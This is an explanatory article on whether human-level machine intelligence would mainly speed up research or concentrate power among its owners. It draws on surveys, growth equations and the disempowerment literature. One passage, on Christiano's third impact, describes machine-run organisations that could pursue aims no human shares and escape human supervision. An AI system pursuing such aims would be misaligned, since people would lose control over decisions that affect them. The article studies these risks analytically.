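# Human-level machine intelligence in the long run: faster progress or power for its owners

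## The question and the ideas it rests on

Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a hypothetical stage of artificial intelligence at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. No such machines exist yet, and people who expect them disagree about the long run. Some expect research to speed up many times over, so that medicine and other fields make advances in years that would otherwise take generations. Others expect that people who can no longer sell their work will also lose the political influence it gave them, and that those who own or command the machines will make the decisions. This second expectation applies even if AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend, a property researchers call alignment, because the controllers would still decide what the systems do.

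### HLMI and today's systems

The definition comes from AI Impacts, a Californian research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 (in its questionnaires, the H in HLMI stands for "high-level"). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told respondents to set aside any task in which being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to judge feasibility, not adoption. HLMI in this sense could therefore exist for years while most people still went to work. The same surveys cover full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation at lower cost than people. Since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, one would expect HLMI and full automation to arrive close together.

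Today's systems fall well short of either. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures them by how long the tasks they can finish would take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a preview of the Mythos model from the AI company Anthropic reached an 80% success rate on software tasks that take an expert about three hours. Newer models manage longer tasks. But people still choose most of the tasks and check many of the results, and software is one of the fields where AI is strongest. A machine that wrote perfect code but could not do physical work would not count as HLMI. The AI Impacts milestones include wiring a house, and the occupations include surgeon and truck driver.

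### Capital, wages and leverage

Capital means productive assets that somebody can own, such as factories, computers, robots and AI models. A taxi driver has capital if he owns his cab rather than renting it by the shift.

The labour share is the part of national income that pays for work rather than going to owners of capital. If a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and electricity, and $60 of it goes to the staff, its labour share is 60%. The other $40 goes to the owners of the oven and the shop.

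People have political leverage when rulers must pay attention to them because they can withhold something the rulers need. Train drivers have a lot of it because a one-day strike can empty a capital city's offices. Power concentration means that a small group can decide important matters without effective checks by anyone else. This happens on a small scale when one family serves as chair, treasurer and auditor of an apartment block. The family can raise the fees, and no other resident can make it show the accounts.

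The worry about human-level machine intelligence draws on all four ideas. If machines do the work, labour's share of income shrinks and more income goes to the owners of capital. People whose work nobody needs can't put pressure on anyone by striking, so the owners of the machines have less reason to listen to them or anyone else. Each step is open to dispute, including the first, since economists disagree about whether wages would fall at all.

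### How the question arose

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He considered whether people could control the machine, but not which people would control it.

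Good also thought that such a machine would more likely than not appear before the year 2000. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, lists this beside a prediction by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who said in the same year that within two decades machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon's description is close to the modern definition of HLMI, and his deadline was 1985. These failed forecasts are a reason to be careful with dates, but they do not weaken Good's argument about what would follow, because it is conditional on the machine existing.

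The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posed the question in roughly its present form in a 2014 essay, which identified three impacts of machine intelligence as the largest.

The first was growth at least ten times faster, above all in knowledge. Christiano began with a deliberately crude story in which a year of human effort halves the cost of the hardware and software that does a given job, and machines then take over that effort. At half the cost, the next halving takes six months, the one after it three, and so on, so that progress becomes infinitely fast within twelve months. Christiano did not believe this literally, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, but guessed that this difficulty would stop the process only far beyond human level. Christiano also argued from history. Ten thousand years ago the world economy took over 1,500 years to double, compared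 with about 150 years in the seventeenth century and about 15 in the twentieth. Christiano acknowledged that the decades since 1950 do not fit this trend.

The second impact was falling wages. Machines at first make many workers more valuable, as carriages made horses more valuable, but later replace them. People then get their income mainly from owning some of the machines. Christiano thought that both this and faster growth were likely, and that they would be good for human welfare on balance.

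The third was more speculative and, to Christiano, more important. Until now, human wishes have been almost the only force that steers the future on purpose. A company can pursue profit as if it were its own goal, but it consists of people and has to answer to people. Once machines do the managing and investing as well, some organisations might go on pursuing aims that no human shares. A few billion people could hardly supervise the equivalent of several trillion knowledge workers. This differs from power concentration, in which some humans do get what they want, but both arise because most people no longer take part in the decisions.

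Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, who work on AI policy, surveyed the wider literature in 2022 and sorted AI's possible long-term impacts into five areas: science, cooperation, power, the ways societies form beliefs, and values. Science and power are separate areas in their scheme, and each could change the far future without the other. They saw four ways AI could speed up science. It could make scientists more productive, free more people to become scientists, increase the money available for research, or do the research itself, and they thought the last could have the most dramatic effects. They expected AI to shift the balance of power but could not say whether towards more equality or less. They also noted that these impacts could come before human-level machines.

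### Four combinations

Faster progress is a claim about how quickly knowledge grows, and power concentration is a claim about who decides. Neither rules the other out. A dictatorship can cure diseases, and a democracy can have HLMI and still find that clinical trials take as long as they ever did. Jessica Brandt and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, drew a similar grid of four worlds for a survey of foreign policy experts; Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, set AI capability against the governance that forms around it. With speed of progress and distribution of power as the two axes, the four cases look roughly like this for a woman who learns at sixty that she has Parkinson's disease:

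- Fast progress, shared power: she can expect a cure within a few years, lives comfortably without a job, and can help to vote out a government that manages the machines badly.
- Fast progress, concentrated power: she may get the same cure and the same comfort, but from owners who can stop providing them and whom she has no means of removing.
- Slow progress, shared power: she grows old much as a patient in a rich democracy does now, perhaps with shorter working hours before she retires, and treatments get a little better each decade.
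- Slow progress, concentrated power: she loses her wage, waits for treatments that come no sooner than before, and has nobody in office who depends on her support.

The first of these is plainly the best and the last is the worst. The middle two are harder to rank. Someone with an incurable illness has a reason to prefer fast progress, even under concentrated power. But someone who expects such power to last for centuries has a reason to accept a later cure to avoid it.

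### What AI researchers expect

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked the researchers to suppose that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity.

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (for instance, people soon flourish far more than now) | 10% | 23% |
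| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (for instance, humanity dies out) | 5% | 9% |

The medians add up to only 75% because each one is the middle answer for its own row. In the top row, the mean is more than double the median, which suggests that a minority thought an extremely good outcome very likely. 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

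The categories do not separate progress from power, so the table does not show how many people had the second outcome in mind. Grace and colleagues came closer when they asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. 71% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI that worsens inequality by benefiting certain individuals disproportionately, and 73% did for authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations. The scenario closest to the subject here, in which near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless, ranked ninth of the eleven for extreme concern. Respondents may have thought it less bad or only less likely within thirty years, and their answers don't show which. They were experts on AI, with no special knowledge of economics or politics.

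A newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. Its members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction. In spring 2026, 57.5% of its experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the general public.

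The panel's conditional forecasts are more useful because they cover both halves of the question. They compare a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, with a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects US life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 by 2100 under rapid progress and 85 under slow progress. Under rapid progress, yearly economic growth in rich countries would reach 5% in 2050, up from about 2% in recent decades. That is a large increase but far below Christiano's factor of ten, though the median expert gives a one-in-ten chance that growth would be 10% or more. The experts expect hardly any extra growth in developing countries, and some doubt that the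 gains would reach everyone even in rich ones.

The panel that expects longer lives in the rapid scenario also sees a serious risk to self-government in it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that this scenario would turn two of today's eight largest democracies authoritarian by 2040. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, CFR (2026), one of the top fears was that AI companies will gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

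### How soon HLMI could arrive

The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. For full automation of labour, the 50% date was 2116, even though the two definitions are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The HLMI forecasts are also weak evidence about any particular decade because they depended heavily on how the question was worded. Respondents who named a year for a fixed probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a fixed year put it 34 years away.

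Later forecasts mostly use narrower definitions that leave out physical work. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AI can outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 (2047 among superforecasters). The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group of forecasters closer to the AI safety community gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task.

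The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By November they had changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without its AI ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

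Their biggest reason was a METR study of Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks on it and estimated that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR guessed that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Under their own model, the chance of a figure that high by November had been less than 4%.

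This relies heavily on one study of one company. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, METR's 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and the public version of the report omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause. But the slower forecasts have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had overestimated it only slightly. That makes 2050 look late for machines that can do the thinking in office and laboratory work, and the next few years a serious possibility. HLMI in the full sense would take longer, because robots would also have to learn the work of electricians and surgeons. The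 November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

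## The case that human-level machines would speed up research

New ideas come from people who think and experiment, but researchers are scarce and their number grows by a few per cent a year at most. Machines that can do the same work can multiply far faster, because a company that has trained one can run as many copies as it has computers for. Research effort might then rise a thousandfold or more, and discoveries should come faster even if most of the extra effort is wasted.

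Two versions of the argument are especially detailed. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* applies it to medicine. Amodei used to work in biology and neuroscience and now runs Anthropic, which gives him a commercial interest in the answer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the argument to technology as a whole and gives numerical estimates.

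### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei predicts that "powerful AI" will let biology and medicine make the next 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. Amodei defines this as an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, so it falls a little short of HLMI, but it can control laboratory robots and direct human technicians. Amodei argues that such an AI would also choose the experiments and invent the instruments, in response to biologists' common objection that AI can only analyse the data they already have.

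The prediction has three steps. The first is that a few discoveries drive most progress. Amodei estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. Examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR gene editing.

With more talent, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some came much later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. The successful projects were often small, and nobody expected much from them, so money does not seem to have been the main constraint. Most of the discoveries don't depend on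 one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

The last step is that nearly everything else in medicine follows from these discoveries, so that treatments speed up along with them.

The tenfold figure is the weakest part of the case. The CRISPR story shows that one discovery could have been made earlier, but it doesn't show how many others could already be made. Amodei presents the figure as a guess, backed by a biologist's experience.

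Amodei does not think that intelligence can do everything, and names five factors that limit what more of it can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data can be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
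- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws are absolute.

Over time, researchers can get around some of these limits, for example by using cells in a dish where they once needed an animal experiment. But some waiting always remains, because each project needs a few rounds of trial and error even when many run side by side. This is why Amodei is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. Amodei thinks AI will probably improve itself, as in Good's 1965 argument, but that this will matter less than people imagine, because experiments would still slow down even a much smarter machine.

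### What Amodei expects by the end of the decade

The predictions cover the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives:

- **Infectious disease:** reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections.
- **Cancer:** cases and deaths both down by 95% or more, with some rare and stubborn types left over.
- **Genetic disease:** embryo screening prevents most of it, and a successor to CRISPR cures most of the people who already have it.
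- **Alzheimer's:** prevention, though existing damage may be very hard to reverse.
- **Mental illness:** cures for most conditions, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction.
- **Lifespan:** about 150 years, double the present figure.

The lifespan figure extrapolates from the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75. Another century's progress, made in much less time, might double it again. Amodei acknowledges that the first doubling came mostly from preventing child deaths, while the second would have to come from slowing ageing. He also acknowledges that nobody could confirm a lifespan of 150 within ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much more cautious, expecting a life expectancy of 95 by 2100 under rapid progress.

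Amodei is less confident about poor countries, because politics and corruption matter more there than inventions do. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within the same five to ten years, and suggests the goal of making the developing world healthier by then than rich countries are today. His "dream scenario" for their economies is growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Ten years of that would raise incomes from about $2,000 a head, as in sub-Saharan Africa, to about $12,000, roughly China's present level. He says this won't happen by default.

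### The equation for ideas

How much extra research effort would a tenfold speed-up take? Economists have a standard equation for this, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. It can be written as

dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- **A** is the level of technology. For a whole economy it usually means how much people can produce with a given amount of labour and capital. **dA/dt** is the speed at which it rises.
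- **R** is research effort.
- **θ** (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how well extra effort adds up at any one time. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas a year. If λ = 0.5, it takes four times as many, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, θ · R^λ · A^(−β). The same number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate forever if β is zero, but if β is above zero, each advance makes the next one harder, and steady growth takes more and more research.

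*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) documents this second pattern in every area it covers. The best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Medicine follows the same pattern. Life expectancy has risen by about two years a decade since 1950, while the effective number of researchers behind those gains has grown almost 16-fold, according to a summary of the work by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

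For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 if λ = 1, or at 2.4 if λ = 0.75. With a β of 2.4, each time technology doubles, the same research effort produces less than a fifth of the percentage growth it did before. Research effort therefore has to keep growing for technology to grow at a steady rate. Growth is steady when R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If effort grows 4% a year, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, technology grows 1.25% a year, close to the rate rich economies have had.

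These numbers are less certain than they look, because it is hard to know which research to count. Erdil and colleagues recount that Bloom's team wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up, because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it and nobody could add up the research behind them. Erdil and colleagues also found that in many fields, no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. This probably reflects short and noisy records more than useless research, but it means nobody knows λ and β precisely.

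### How much effort a century takes

If we move all the terms in A to the left-hand side of the equation and add up over time, we find that total progress depends only on the sum of R^λ over the years. We can therefore ignore β when working out what it takes to compress a century of progress into a shorter period, and compare the sum of R^λ over the century with the sum over the shorter period.

Suppose research effort would have grown by 4% a year without AI. After a century it would be 55 times today's level. With λ = 1, the century's effort adds up to (e^4 − 1)/0.04, or about 1,340 years' worth of today's effort. To fit that into ten years, the world would need about 134 times today's effort on average.

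With λ = 0.5, each year contributes the square root of its effort, so the century's total is (e^2 − 1)/0.02, or about 319. Matching that total in ten years requires the square root of effort to be about 32 in each year, which takes roughly 1,000 times today's effort. The table gives the constant multiple of today's effort needed for this speed-up and two others.

| λ | 50 years in 5 | 100 years in 10 | 100 years in 1 |
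|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 134 | 1,340 |
| 0.75 | 66 | 250 | 5,500 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 1,000 | 102,000 |

A tenfold speed-up thus takes far more than ten times the effort, partly because some work is duplicated and partly because the machines have to supply early the much larger effort that people would have put in later in the century. That growth in effort also makes the two ends of Amodei's range very different. Fifty years of progress in five and a hundred in ten are both tenfold speed-ups, but the second takes about four times as much effort if λ = 1.

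The last column shows that the equation leaves out waiting time. With enough effort, the equation allows a century of progress in one year, or even in an afternoon. Amodei rejects the one-year figure because experiments take time, which no value of λ can account for.

The table can also be compared with Amodei's description of powerful AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of working researchers at about ten million. A million copies of an AI, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would match those ten million and so only double the world's research effort. Five million copies at a hundred times human speed would add about fifty times today's effort. That is enough for 50 years of progress in five if λ = 1, but not for a century in ten. The numbers are more favourable for biology alone, since most of the copies could work on it, and Amodei would add that a genius is worth more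 than an average researcher. But at the lower speed, the prediction depends much more on the quality of the machines' ideas than on the number of copies.

### Where the effort would come from

MacAskill, a philosopher, and Moorhouse, a researcher, base their case on growth rates. They estimate that human research effort grows by at most 4% a year, while that of AI systems grows 25-fold a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach the second figure by multiplying two growth rates. The first comes from training. Developers have been using about 4.5 times as much computing power each year to train their largest models, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together these have the effect of increasing training more than tenfold a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that this makes models of the same ability ten times cheaper to run each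 year. Falling prices support this assumption. In late 2022 it cost $20 to have a leading model process a million tokens (pieces of words), and less than three years later a better model did it for about $0.04. The second rate is the growth in computing power available for running models, which is about 2.5-fold a year. Ten times 2.5 is 25, so the number of equally capable AI researchers the world could run would grow 25-fold each year. The estimate doesn't include any improvement in the researchers' ability.

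MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as growth 600 times faster than that of human effort, since 2,400% is 600 times 4%. Measured by doubling time, AI effort grows only about 80 times faster, since it doubles in about 11 weeks and human effort in about 18 years. The estimate may also overstate how much extra training reduces the compute needed to run a model. According to a calculation in a footnote to the full paper, halving that compute takes four times as much effective training. At that rate, AI effort would grow about 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold.

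The next step is parity, the point at which AI adds as much to research as a doubling of the number of human researchers would. Until then, AI's rapid growth hardly shows in the total, because it starts from so little. Afterwards it dominates. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer two scenarios for the ten years that follow:

| Yearly growth after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2-fold |
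| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| Total rise over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative case, humans and AI each supply one unit of research effort at parity. A year later humans supply 1.04 units and AI supplies 5, and the year after that humans supply 1.08 and AI supplies 25. From then on, human effort barely affects the total.

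MacAskill and Moorhouse use the equation above to convert effort into progress, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which allows for duplication and for ideas getting harder to find. They think λ might be higher for machines. Among people, some of what looks like duplication may happen because the most able go into research first and each new recruit is a little less able than the last. This would not apply to copies of an AI. On these assumptions, a century of progress in a decade requires effort to rise at least 600-fold, or roughly double every year. (The table above gives 250 for the same λ because it holds effort steady. If effort climbs through the decade, it has to end well above its average.) The conservative scenario far exceeds this and yields more than 300 years of progress.

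Because experiments and equipment would slow research down, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. That scenario assumes that computing power for running models grows a thousandfold in ten years, which is a lot to assume if training has stopped growing for lack of electricity. But even with no new chips, algorithms improving 2.5-fold a year would multiply effort by about 9,500 over the decade, so most of the scenario could fail without affecting the result.

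### When growth feeds on itself

A century of progress in a decade would be a finite speed-up, whereas Good's argument and Christiano's crude story describe progress that keeps accelerating. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, works out when the equation for ideas produces this acceleration.

Once machines do all the research, R depends on the number of machines instead of the number of people, and better technology makes it possible to build more machines. In the simplest version, λ is 1 and the number of machines grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A then gives a growth rate proportional to A^(1−β), so β determines whether growth slows, holds steady or accelerates. If β is above 1, growth slows as technology advances, even though machines do all the research. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is below 1, growth accelerates so sharply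 that A becomes infinite at a definite date. With β = 0.5, that date is 100 years away if growth starts at 2% a year, and ten years away if it starts at 20%. Nothing real becomes infinite, so this result means that growth would become extremely fast until something outside the equation stopped it.

The estimates of β for the whole economy, 2.4 and 3.1, are far above 1, which seems to rule out an explosion in the simple version of the model, where machines automate only research and people still produce all the goods, including the machines. Aghion and colleagues also consider an economy in which machines do part of the production. With research fully automated, their condition for an explosion becomes λ/β > 1 − α, where α is the share of production that machines have taken over. For λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, an α of about 0.69 is enough. HLMI would bring α to 1, since by definition it can do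 every task. Machines that could do only office and laboratory thinking would leave α much lower. On these estimates, explosive growth therefore depends on robots, although the public argument is mostly about thinking.

Software might be an exception. If AI systems doing research make AI software more efficient, more of them can run on the same computers, without new factories. Progress then accelerates by itself if λ is greater than β for software. MacAskill and Moorhouse read the existing estimates as mostly favourable to this condition and put the chance of such a feedback loop at about even. They include the loop in their aggressive scenario but not in their conservative one.

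### What the conclusion depends on

All of this assumes that machines can replace people in every part of research. If they can do only most of it, the result depends on whether more of one input can make up for too little of another. The condition with α assumes that it can. Aghion and colleagues think it more natural to assume that the weakest research task limits output, in which case a single essential task that only people can do is enough to prevent an explosion. Growth could still be faster than now. As machines take over more tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the ones that remain, and if this continues at a steady pace, technology grows at a higher but constant rate.

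Even full automation may not be enough to speed up growth. Computers perform about 100 billion times as many operations per second as they did during the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated, because other things that matter, such as the efficiency of power plants, have improved only a little. Better researchers also might not find ideas that are inherently hard to find. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing and point out that AI might improve the fishermen but "wouldn't change what is in the pond".

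The thousandfold margin in MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate also depends on whether extra thinking can make up for a lack of laboratories. When they include experiments and equipment in the equation, they assume that it always can, though with diminishing returns. If laboratories don't grow at all, their method then requires about a 7,000-fold increase in thinking, which is within the increase they allow for. But they also try a less favorable formula, in which each tenfold increase in effort adds only a fixed amount to the speed of progress. A ten million-fold increase then makes technology grow only about 13 times as fast, even assuming that ideas never get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this formula the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

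No data can yet show which formula is right, because the world's research effort has grown about 20-fold since 1930, and the two are difficult to tell apart over that range. The argument extrapolates to a ten-million-fold increase. It seems safe to conclude that research would speed up considerably if machines could do all of it, since even the more pessimistic formula gives a large increase. A precise multiple such as ten is much less certain, and also depends on nobody agreeing to slow AI down.

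MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of a century of progress in a decade is an average across all fields. They point out that mathematics, computer science and other subjects that need few experiments could supply the whole speed-up while medicine made no progress. Amodei's prediction is about medicine, the field where they say waiting for experiments matters most.

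## The case that people who are not needed for production lose political power

Amodei expects AI to compress a century of medical progress into a decade, but he also worries that it could undermine democracy. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, he argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the whole population. Without that need, ordinary citizens would have no economic leverage, and a small, very wealthy group could in effect control government policy. He worries that this is already starting to happen.

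The argument has four premises:

1. Rulers need large numbers of people to work, pay taxes, fight and administer.
2. People can refuse to do these things, which gives them political leverage.
3. HLMI removes the need, because machines can do all of this better and more cheaply.
4. Rights that nobody in power has a reason to respect tend to erode.

If all four premises are true, most people's rights will tend to erode after HLMI arrives. The third premise nearly follows from the definition of HLMI. But rulers stop needing people only when machines actually do the work, and a country could keep human judges or soldiers by law.

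The fourth premise is more open to dispute, because rulers may have other reasons to respect people's rights. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and power by Drago and Laine (2025), gives three reasons why states have come to treat people better over the past few centuries. Moral and political ideas changed after the Enlightenment, growing wealth made it affordable to help the poor, and states benefited from having free, educated and prosperous citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to increase wealth, affect moral and political ideas in complicated ways, and end the benefit to states of having such citizens. The argument therefore holds only if that benefit was a major reason why states came to treat people better. This is a historical question, and the most relevant cases are oil states and the spread of the vote.

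### What people can withhold

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper that gave this worry its usual name, distinguishes two ways in which people keep economies and states working for them. People do it deliberately when they vote or boycott a company, and without trying because economies and states need them to function. Kulveit and colleagues think the second way matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy or a state that could do without them.

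Workers have bargaining power because they can leave for another employer. Drago and Laine give the example of Silicon Valley companies that do their employees' laundry to keep good programmers from going to a competitor. Wages also give people a say in what the economy produces. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and a café that sells bad coffee loses its customers. If machines do the work, employers no longer need to keep workers happy, and more of the spending comes from the machines' owners, companies and governments. People with an allowance from the state would still be customers, but the state would decide how much they could spend.

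Tax revenue comes mostly from what people earn and spend. In 2022, corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of tax revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. People can emigrate, hide their income or work less, so a government that wants more revenue has a reason to build schools and keep the courts honest. After automation, most tax revenue would come from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. The government would then have more reason to look after power stations and data centres, and to listen to the companies' owners, who could still threaten to leave.

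Strikes work when an employer can't replace the strikers quickly. A new train driver needs months of training, but a new copy of an AI model can start almost at once. Robots take longer to build, so office workers would probably lose this leverage before nurses and electricians do. Workers can lose it while they still have their jobs, because the employer only needs to be able to replace them.

**Armies** restrain governments in two ways, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If a government does too much harm to the people its soldiers come from, the army may overthrow it or let others do so. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, such as to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons would carry out such orders, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it starts. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button",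 so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Officials can delay an order, leak it or refuse to carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the government can control the AI systems that replace them, those systems would take no bribes, build no power base of their own and raise no objections of conscience. Citizens would benefit from less corruption and better public services, but they would lose the protection of officials who refuse illegal orders. Alignment does not help and may make things worse, since an aligned system will not refuse its controllers. Developers could build systems that put the law above a minister's orders, but someone would have to choose to do that, and outsiders would need a way to check it.

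People could lose these kinds of leverage at different times. If machines did all of a country's office work but its soldiers were still human, strikes by office staff would achieve nothing, yet the government would still depend on people who could refuse to shoot. People would lose all their leverage only if machines took over policing and war as well as production.

### How pressure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues begin with competition between firms. A company that insists on human managers will lose to one whose AI systems make better decisions faster. The law adds to this pressure, because employers must provide people with a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but have almost no comparable obligations to AI systems. Expectations also add to it. If students think machines will soon do accountancy, fewer of them will train for it, and firms that can't find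 accountants will have another reason to buy the machines.

The result could be what they call relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but matter less and less. Suppose household incomes triple while the economy grows a hundredfold. Households' share of the economy falls to 3% of what it was. This may not trouble them until they want something scarce, such as land or energy, and have to bid against data centre operators for it. Relative disempowerment could then become absolute, meaning that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

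Culture is the least familiar part of their argument. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, and a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. This has limited how harmful a successful ideology can be. If AI systems write, choose and pass on most of what people read and watch, an ideology could spread widely without human followers who can support it. Even if the content is harmless, people may have little influence over how culture develops. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever but who remain marginal in the countries around them.

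Even a healthy state might fail to correct an economy that had stopped serving people, because companies can use their profits to influence the state, as the tobacco industry did for decades. AI companies already have a reason to resist some regulation. Remedies can also shift the problem from the economy to politics. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would be poor, but citizens who used to fund the state would live on its payments. They would lose their economic leverage over the state, which would gain some over them.

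This last point is convincing, but influence between the economy, culture and the state can also do good. Voters can regulate companies, and a popular movement can change a law. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that such influence can work either way. They expect decline because the incentive to replace people exists in all three areas at once, leaving none of them able to correct the others.

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this argument leaves out resistance. In it, every feedback loop makes things worse, and society slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička instead expects major social conflict, possibly before the machines arrive. Depositors who think a bank will fail can bring down even a sound one by withdrawing their money. People who expect to lose their livelihoods may likewise act on that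 expectation.

Jedlička is probably right that the decline would not be smooth, but that doesn't mean the resistance would succeed. Much would depend on its timing. People who protest while the economy and the army still need them are in a much stronger position than people who wait until they have lost their jobs to machines. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing the use of AI, similarly urges governments to pass such a tax early, because they may later lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

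### Why the powerful would stop investing in people

Drago and Laine look at the same change from the side of states, companies and other powerful organisations. They argue that these organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxes or profits, and can affect who stays in power, through votes or the threat of revolt. The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine think AI that can replace workers is more like oil than like the steam engine, because it takes a lot of capital to develop, few organisations control it, and it earns money without needing many people.

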